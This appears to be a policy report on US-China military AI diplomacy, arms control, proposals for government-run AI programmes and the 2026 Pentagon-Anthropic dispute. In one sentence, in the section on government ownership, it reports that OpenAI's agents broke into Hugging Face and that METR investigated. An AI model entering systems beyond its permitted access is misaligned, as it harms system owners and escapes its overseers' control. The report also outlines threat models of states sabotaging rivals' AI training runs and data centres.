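Hotlines require less of rivals than arms limits do. They are a confidence-building measure, meaning they lower the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A hotline needs no verification, but it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

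Incident notices are more useful in some emergencies than others. If a Chinese drone malfunctioned and hit an American ship, Beijing might persuade Washington that it was an accident by calling quickly, sharing technical data and grounding similar drones. The false report about the Chinese ship in 2026 is a harder case. American officers could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but a real smuggler would also have denied it, and the call would have warned the crew.

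Rules on use can be verified only in part. No one can check compliance with a ban on weapons that choose human targets by themselves in advance, but investigators can sometimes work out afterwards what happened, as Ukrainian technicians did with Russia's V2U drones.

### When limits have held

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international body would have controlled uranium and all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once that body was running. The Soviet Union would have had to accept the controls while its rival still had the only bombs and the knowledge of how to make them, and it refused. One study in Hatz's review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, while another also cites secrecy, domestic politics and the beginning of the Cold War as causes.

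The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did much better. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons, and the others that joined promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Hatz reports the argument that the treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

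The treaty mostly limited other countries, which made it easier for Washington and Moscow to support. By that logic, the United States and China might be more willing to keep dangerous AI from armed groups than to limit their own drones. But Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so Beijing would have to change a policy that has benefited it.

Easy verification isn't enough to keep limits in place either. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without an agreed successor (Hilotin 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*). Both countries know how to count missiles, but relations between them had collapsed over Ukraine.

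### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for care in developing military AI, according to the White House. The commitment was one sentence long, with no definitions and no way to check compliance. But the two leaders made this narrow promise about AI even though China had broken off broader nuclear arms control talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms for Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

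Trump and Xi went a little further in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The Americans called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the two sides probably mean the same thing. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

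On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This sounds more like a conversation about commercial models than about weapons. The National Interest analysis recommends including military officers and technical experts in such a channel, and agreeing in advance what counts as an "AI-enabled attack" or a "loss of control" and which incidents require an immediate call.

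The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China had threatened to retaliate. Neither government seems to have said publicly who will answer the incident channel or what they will report through it.

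Vladimir Putin joined them the same day, and the three presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps. They repeated the 1985 formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The Arms Control Association noted that Xi didn't repeat China's usual demand that the Americans and Russians first make deep cuts to their arsenals. That may be a small opening, or just politeness at a summit he was hosting.

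All of this happened while the White House was still promising to win the AI race, which is weak evidence against the critics' claim that talk of a race prevents agreement. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Votes and summits

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. These weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, and some use no AI. The Assembly's resolutions aren't binding, but the votes show which states object. The vote was 152 to 4 with 11 abstentions in December 2023, 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions in December 2024, and 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions in December 2025. The United States voted in favour the first two times and against the third, when Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted no and China abstained. In October 2026, 163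 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

Russia has argued for years that the existing laws of war are sufficient and that any new talks belong in a forum in Geneva where every member has a veto.

The United States has similarly retreated at a series of summits on responsible military AI. More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a statement at The Hague in 2023. At Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a "blueprint for action" but China did not. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a non-binding declaration of principles, Reuters reported, but neither the United States nor China did. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but fear restricting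 themselves while adversaries don't. Some delegates also blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe.

Washington's change of position probably had more to do with the change of administration than with verification, since the 2026 declaration was no harder to check than the ones the United States had accepted before.

### Geneva, November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At the first expert session of 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate from a draft text rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

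The parties met from 16 to 20 November for a review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year, and around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. After a night of argument, the delegates agreed early on 21 November to a weaker plan. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of experts will spend two years developing an instrument and then recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

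Russia did the most to block a stronger result. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting, says diplomats accused the Russians of filibustering from the first day, while American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. The United States still resisted a binding treaty and proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* also lists Israel as an opponent. According to the Guardian, South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding result. Some of the reluctant countries said existing humanitarian law covers these weapons.

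China was among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. But in a 2022 paper for the same talks, it proposed banning only weapons that meet five conditions at once, including that nobody can stop them after launch. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would barely restrict China.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, says such a treaty can take only 15 months. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties. A treaty without them might still make autonomous attacks on people less acceptable, but it would not limit their armies.

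### Pacing the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed three steps to slow the companies that build frontier models, the Indian news agency ANI reported. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it improves its models, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

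Evaluators embedded in AI companies could solve part of the verification problem, because they can see training runs that satellites can't. But this requires the organization being inspected to admit outsiders. Chinese companies might do so under a deal between the two governments, but it is hard to imagine the People's Liberation Army agreeing.

Amodei's critics worry about how quickly the United States could lose its lead. At the current gap and pace on Epoch's index, the lead would disappear in about 14 months if American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies kept theirs. Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because they learn from American models. If half their progress came from copying, and that half slowed as much as American progress did, the lead would last about 27 months.

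American companies that agreed on a pace could also break competition law, so they would probably need the government's permission. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails makes permission unlikely for now. Some people suspect that the leading companies want rules that keep smaller rivals out.

The third step has a more basic difficulty. Washington wants both countries to slow down while it keeps its lead, and it is tightening chip controls to protect that lead. Beijing has as much reason to distrust that offer as Moscow had to distrust the Baruch Plan. A deal would need to give China something, perhaps access to chips, but larger concessions would be less acceptable to Congress.

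A slower frontier would also leave most military AI alone, since submarine detection and drone guidance don't depend on next year's best language model.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They assume that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence, since the winner might dominate everyone else. A country that suspected such an attempt would sabotage it, so each country should expect its own attempt to fail and decide against it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

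*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a country could respond in escalating steps to a rival's dash for superintelligence. The country would begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack the power and cooling of its data centres, and as a last resort bomb them. To keep this stable, governments would tell each other what they would treat as such a dash, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack killed fewer people. This would not require a treaty or trust between the countries.

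The main objection is that the threat of sabotage may be believable only when it is too late. Suppose country B counts losing the race to country A as a loss of 100, thinks sabotage would work half the time, and counts the risk of war from trying it as a loss of 20. If B gives A's project a 10 percent chance of success, sabotage avoids an expected loss of 5 but adds a loss of 20, so B does nothing. Sabotage is worthwhile only once B puts the chance above 40 percent. By then A may be nearly finished, and A has a strong incentive to make the project look less advanced than it is.

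Mutual assured destruction is simpler, because a leader threatens to respond to a nuclear attack that everyone can see. To sabotage a rival's AI project, a leader has to attack first, based on a guess about what is happening inside a data centre. Ordinary commercial research might look like a rush to build superintelligence, and a real rush might rely on a new method that needs few extra chips. Even successful sabotage might only delay the project, because the company would keep copies of its models and its staff would still know how they had built them.

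Leaders might also never carry out the threat, for the same reasons Rendall and colleagues doubted that a race would lead to war. The threat won't deter if those doubts are right, but if they are wrong, a mistaken accusation could start a war.

The most persuasive point Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can make in reply is that they are describing what states would do anyway, and that it is better to discuss it beforehand. But the two governments would need something like the incident channel agreed in September, staffed by people who understand data centres, to tell each other where the limits are. Deterrence by sabotage therefore relies on more cooperation than it first seems to.

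### How impractical agreement is

Modest agreements with China are practical even during competition. Biden got a promise on nuclear launch, and Trump got a dialogue and an incident channel, both while the United States was restricting China's access to chips. The promise has lasted two years, though it has probably never been tested. The channel is too new to judge. A better test will come the next time an AI system causes a dangerous mistake and Washington or Beijing has to decide whether to use the channel.

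The official has a stronger case on binding, verified limits on autonomous weapons or models. Nobody has agreed any, and software that can change overnight is a real problem for verification. But the record doesn't show that China is mainly to blame. Russia obstructed the Geneva talks, and the United States voted against a resolution it had supported twice and declined to sign principles that no one would have enforced. China has often chosen positions that require it to give up little, and its offers on autonomous weapons remain mostly untested because the United States hasn't taken them up. American officials could easily test them by asking Beijing to define, in writing, which autonomous weapons it would give up. A useless definition would give them much better evidence for their claim than they have now.

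## Proposals for a government-run programme

Even if the United States and China agreed on limits, each would still have to decide who should fund, build, own and control its military AI. The Pentagon now gets its most capable models from private companies. Since 2024 several officials and advisers have wanted the federal government to do more of this work itself. It could own the computers and run a company's model on them, own the model as well, or employ the people who train it. The recent American proposals tend to involve less government control than their names suggest.

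### The commission's call for a Manhattan Project

The most ambitious proposal is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report.

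The commissioners listed two actions. They wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund those contracts. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in defence procurement. A chipmaker with more orders than it could fill would then have to serve the programme before its other customers. The companies would do the work. The commissioners did not say how much money Congress should provide or who would own the resulting models. Congress does not seem to have created the programme.

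They also defined the goal loosely. They described AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, which would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Those two standards could be met years apart, and an official deciding when to stop funding the programme would need to know which one Congress meant.

This proposal depends on the race framing. American companies are already trying to build AGI with their own money, so public money would mainly add speed. The extra speed is worth paying for only if another country might build it first and would gain a lasting advantage from doing so. A government could also use such contracts to demand better security, but neither of the commissioners' two actions does that.

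### How far the analogy holds

The original Manhattan Project was the secret American effort to build the first atomic bomb.

| | Manhattan Project | The commission's AGI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $2 billion, roughly $35 billion in today's prices | No figure |
| Duration | About three years, from Army control in 1942 to the first test in July 1945 | No end date |
| Rival | Germany, which had decided against a crash programme in 1942 | China, not known to be racing to AGI |
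| Goal | A working bomb | AI that at least matches people at all mental work |
| Owner of the plants | The federal government | Not stated |

The Manhattan Project most resembles frontier AI in how its money was spent. Most of the $2 billion went to enormous plants for making uranium and plutonium, and only a small part to the physicists who designed the bomb. Most spending on frontier AI likewise goes to data centres, which use a great deal of electricity. Companies also did much of the work in the 1940s, as they do in AI now. DuPont built and ran the government-owned plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

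DuPont made plutonium for the Manhattan Project for a fee of one dollar, but it gave up little because it had no other customer for plutonium. An AI company that handed its best model to the government would lose its main source of revenue and would want far more in return. There is also no test for AGI as obvious as detonating a bomb.

Germany's part in the story makes the Manhattan Project an awkward analogy. By late 1944 American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason, and the work carried on. A programme started because of a race acquires plants, staff and a budget, and can easily continue after the race ends.

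### The Genesis Mission

A year after the commission reported, Trump used the same comparison for a different kind of project. In an executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project and directed the Department of Energy to build a shared computing platform for science. The department runs the national laboratories, several of which began as Manhattan Project sites.

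The platform would train specialised models on the government's scientific data and connect them to AI agents and robotic laboratories. For example, researchers might want a strong magnet that needs no rare-earth metals, most of which China refines. A model trained on decades of measurements might generate a thousand candidate alloys. A robotic laboratory would make the most promising fifty, and the results would improve the model before the next round.

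The government would own many of the computers, but the order also provides for cloud services and company-owned machines. Laboratory staff would work with companies and universities. Trump left the energy secretary to write the policies on who owns the inventions. He named no sum, and the work depends on whatever money Congress provides. Officials had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first version on at least one problem. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the order as a planning framework and sees it as a chance to modernise oversight of research that could also serve harmful ends, particularly in biotechnology.

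National security is one of the mission's three aims, according to the physics news service AIP, but the fields Trump listed are mostly civilian, such as fusion energy, advanced manufacturing and new materials. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) nevertheless presents the mission as a way "to win and stay ahead in the AI race". Better magnets would be useful even if China did no AI research, so the race framing explains the mission's deadlines and Manhattan Project label better than its scientific goals.

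### Computers the Pentagon would own

The Pentagon's $46 billion request for computing centres is much larger, but all of it is in the reconciliation bill, which Congress seems unwilling to pass. The largest part is the $29.5 billion AI Arsenal initiative, which DefenseScoop describes as a plan to buy supercomputers and pool them for all the armed forces. Another $4.2 billion is for a programme that had no money in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, which reviewed the budget documents, lists the remaining $12.3 billion as data centres with their cooling, power supply and secure rooms. Senators moved some of the reconciliation request into the regular defence bill, but the items MeriTalk described were missile defence, munitions and drones, not computing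 centres.

The Trump administration wants "a unified, government-owned AI architecture" in place of scattered systems, MeriTalk reports. The government would own the machines, but companies would still design the chips and supply most of the models. In June 2026 Trump directed national security agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors and to build high-security computing centres, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Together these plans would protect the Pentagon if a supplier went bankrupt or withdrew. Officials could load a competitor's model onto the same computers without moving any classified data, though they could not make any company keep improving its model.

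Meanwhile, the Army is trying private ownership. It has chosen the investment firm Carlyle to put a data centre on Fort Bliss in Texas, and the developer CyrusOne to put one on Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would finance, build and run both under 50-year leases and could sell spare capacity to other customers, according to Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*. The Army would receive its rent as computing power. The Fort Bliss data centre alone is planned at three gigawatts, more than the local utility's 460,000 customers use combined.

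This costs the Army almost nothing at the start, but it has already affected which security rules the Army will accept. Mother Jones' *Trump's Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026) reports that when the House Armed Services Committee adopted a ban on Chinese-built components in data centres on bases, the Army objected that it would drive away more than $1.3 billion in private capital. That is probably a better argument for government ownership than any argument about a race with China. A department with a lot of classified data needs secure computers whatever China builds, and fear of China mainly affects how many it wants and how soon.

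### Project Agincourt

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and other robotic systems, led by a four-star officer. The armed forces have 11 such top-level commands, and the last new one was Space Command in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). In April he had told Congress to expect a "sub-unified" command within an existing one (Inside Government Contracts). The office work to prepare the new command is called Project Agincourt and is due to be finished by 1 October 2027.

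Government officials would run the command, the military would own the drones, and companies would design and build them. Owen West, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project with Max Strasiser. Under their plan, companies would work directly with military units, and the Pentagon would use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity. Their letter of 19 October gives no date for the first operational tests, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

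The office would control little money. The Army, Navy and Air Force would still do most of the buying, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and the large sums for drones depend on the same stalled bill as the money for the computers. Trump could create the command on his own, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the special buying powers Hegseth wants may need a new law. Senators have drafted their own version, with a separate budget line and the authority to run operational tests but narrower buying powers.

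Rivalry is part of the justification. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, the memo that created West's office, points out that adversaries together make millions of unmanned systems a year. But when Hegseth announced the command, he said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*). West and Strasiser also want commanders in Europe and the Pacific to choose different mixes of equipment. This emphasis on adapting is close to Scharre's adoption competition, and the project would make sense for any army that expects to face cheap drones, whoever sends them.

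The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* quotes their less convincing claim that the American "lead in super intelligence" will help soldiers adapt faster than their enemies. That lead is in large general models, which a $100 guidance module doesn't use.

Suppliers will have a say in what the government thinks it needs. In the same speech Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that is due to identify gaps in American forces by 28 January 2027. Its leaders are Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Musk's and Luckey's companies both sell to the Pentagon.

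### Should the government own the models too?

None of these plans would give the Pentagon its own frontier model. The arguments for giving it one are about theft, control and dependence.

A government laboratory could keep its model on a classified site with no connection to the internet, where rivals could not distil it. Insiders could still leak it, though. Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist at Los Alamos, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a near copy in August 1949. A secret model would also help fewer soldiers, whereas Hegseth wants three million people using AI.

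Ownership would also give officials control over how the armed forces use a model, since no company could forbid a use or change its terms. And it would end the armed forces' dependence on suppliers, which can give a company enough influence to get a senior official to argue against its regulators. In a court case over whether Musk's xAI needed permits, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, declared that the "continued operation" of its Grok model was a matter of "paramount national security", according to Mother Jones.

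The main argument against a government-run programme is its cost. Private investors are putting far more into AI than the $46 billion the Pentagon has requested, which is a one-time sum for computers alone. A government model would need similar sums repeatedly to keep up. If it fell a year behind American companies' models, it would probably be worse than the best Chinese models, which anyone can download.

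The people who know how to train such models also mostly work for the companies. Trump's June directive sets up a reserve of leading experts from outside government, which looks like an admission of this. A reserve might be enough for advice and testing, but training a frontier model takes a large team working full time.

Secrecy would also make the work harder to check. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the independent testing group METR investigated and published its findings. In a government-run programme, officials could classify such a report or keep the investigators out. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war contracts, asked about spending at Hanford, a Manhattan Project site, and the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman learned the details only after he became president. Congressional committees now oversee secret programmes,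 as defenders can point out, but those committees have few people who could judge whether a frontier model is safe.

Finally, China might see such a project as an attempt at dominance. The war that Rendall and colleagues fear would be especially likely if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Chinese leaders can believe that an American company is building a product to sell, but they would find that harder to believe of a programme that Congress had set up for "racing to" AGI. Concentrating the work in a few government sites would also make it an easier target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who expect states to deter one another by sabotage, oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI partly because it would provoke a response. Supporters can reply that Beijing already sees chip controls and a White House promising to win. The objection is still strong against the commission's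 programme, but weak against providing computers to run existing models.

### A laboratory shared between countries

Some people who fear a race to superintelligence want several countries to build advanced AI together. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 because none could easily afford the largest machines alone, and its members share the cost and the results.

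CERN's founding treaty rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. If an AI laboratory operated on the same terms, any results useful to one army would also be available to its enemies. The laboratory's military value would be indirect, since a country that shared in the most powerful system would have less reason to rush to build its own.

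A shared laboratory works only if its members stop racing at home. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else but leave narrower systems alone. The design resembles the Baruch Plan and has the same weakness, because China would have to trust an institution that Washington had helped to design. If China stayed out, the laboratory would look to Beijing like an alliance trying to get ahead. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether governments would agree to the plan.

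The members would also have to agree on who could copy the model. A country that left with a copy could use it to start its own military programme, but few governments would risk depending on the laboratory if they couldn't take a copy when they left. A smaller laboratory that only developed tests and safety methods would avoid much of this problem, because a country that left with those would be no more dangerous to the others. It would also fit with the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects between Washington and Beijing, and neither government would have to stop competing to take part.

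## Buying from AI companies, and who limits the use

Most of the government-run projects are still plans, and for now the Pentagon gets its frontier models through contracts with companies. Software companies usually attach conditions to what they sell, and in 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over two such conditions.

### How the Pentagon buys models

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed the main agreements for frontier models. In July 2025 it offered Anthropic up to $200 million over two years, and that summer it made similar deals with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

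Smaller and newer firms often sell to the Pentagon through the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the department set up in 2015 with an office in Silicon Valley. DIU publishes a problem, such as spotting small drones over a base, and companies answer with a short pitch instead of a full defence bid. DIU pays the most promising companies to build a prototype. If a prototype works, the armed forces can order more without holding a new competition. In January 2026 Hegseth put DIU in charge of adopting commercial products for the whole department, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*.

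That month he also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days, or by early July. The term lets the military use a supplier's AI for anything the law permits. Without it, the military also has to follow the supplier's usage policy, a list of things that customers agree not to do. The law firm Holland & Knight warned its clients that the term would conflict with the usage policies common among AI companies.

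Applying the same rule to every model has practical advantages. A planner may use several companies' models in a day, often inside a product that another company sells, and can't be expected to remember what each company forbids.

### Google and Project Maven

Google had already shown in 2018 that a supplier could decline to continue a military AI contract. It was helping the Pentagon analyse drone video in Project Maven when about 4,000 of its employees signed a letter asking its chief executive to cancel the contract, and several resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, but said it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas.

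Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data company willing to do military work, became a leading supplier and now makes the Maven Smart System. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and later that year its models became the first commercial ones on GenAI.mil. The employees' protest therefore changed which companies did the work for some years, but had little lasting effect on whether it was done.

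Anthropic's position was different from Google's, because it wanted to keep selling to the armed forces and keep two of its conditions.

### The two limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the best account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. A Pentagon security agency had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months. The usage policy for military customers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, since it couldn't see what soldiers asked Claude or switch off a model it had delivered.

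In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to deal with what AI makes possible.

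An agency can often buy phone location records from a data broker without a warrant. Ten analysts could use the records to follow a few hundred people, while an AI model could compile a file on everyone in a city, listing their churches, doctors and friends. Each purchase might be lawful, so an AI company's contract that permits any lawful use would probably allow the agency to compile these files.

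The Pentagon answered that the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. If so, the two limits would have added almost no restrictions. The Pentagon's stronger objection was about authority. Manson and Eastland's *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk* quotes a defence official who said the military would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would need to call the company in real time to get an exception.

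### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions or declare it a supply chain risk, a label for companies whose products might let an enemy sabotage military systems. The first threat implied that the military needed Claude, even though the second would label its maker a security risk.

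Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered on social media that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for departments like the Pentagon to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and banned every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

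The formal paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page justification arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Hegseth signed the designation the next day, declaring the company a threat to national security. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. CBS News reported that Anthropic was the first American company to receive the designation.

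### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the measures | 8 April: judges let the designation stand for now |
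| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
| Result | The government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic are unlawful | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work |

The removal continued while the cases were pending, presumably because the Washington designation remained in force. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a Taiwanese report on a memo that Breaking Defense obtained.

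Lin ruled in August that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, but she left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a model it had already delivered. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.

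The Washington judges looked at much the same facts and asked whether the fear was reasonable. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the department considered authorised. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory change it in an update, so the government didn't have to show malice.

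This reasoning could also apply to OpenAI, Google and xAI, because they train and update their models too. The main difference is that Anthropic had said openly what it didn't want its model to do. A company that wanted to avoid the label might keep such views to itself, and the Pentagon would then know less about the models it buys.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had stretched a law meant for hostile foreigners to cover any government contractor (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, relaying Reuters). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case,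 because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Is the Pentagon still using Claude?

A Department of War spokesperson said the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the department that intercepts foreign communications, may be an exception. Press reports from around April, included in the California court record, described the NSA starting to deploy Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding software flaws, weeks after Hegseth banned the company.

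Michael seems to have kept the two issues apart. In May he told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). When CNBC asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he replied that it did not use it for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer would be compatible with the NSA using Mythos to look for flaws in American networks, but no official seems to have said publicly whether it still does.

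In the same interview, Michael complained that Anthropic forbids using its software for battlefield management and weapons development. According to Lin, Anthropic had narrowed its demands to the two limits before the talks collapsed.

### What the other companies agreed to

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban, according to NDTV's *In Setback For Anthropic, US Court Refuses To Overturn Pentagon Ban*. xAI had signed earlier in February, and Google and Microsoft followed a few months later.

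The public knows little about the other suppliers' terms. Hegseth told Amodei that none of them had ever raised Anthropic's concerns, and his January order implies that contracts signed after early July must allow any lawful use. OpenAI may have obtained something in return. Amodei wrote to his staff that OpenAI and the Pentagon had described a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". He was a rival who had just lost the business, so his view deserves somewhat less weight. If the layer did restrict the same two uses, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic.

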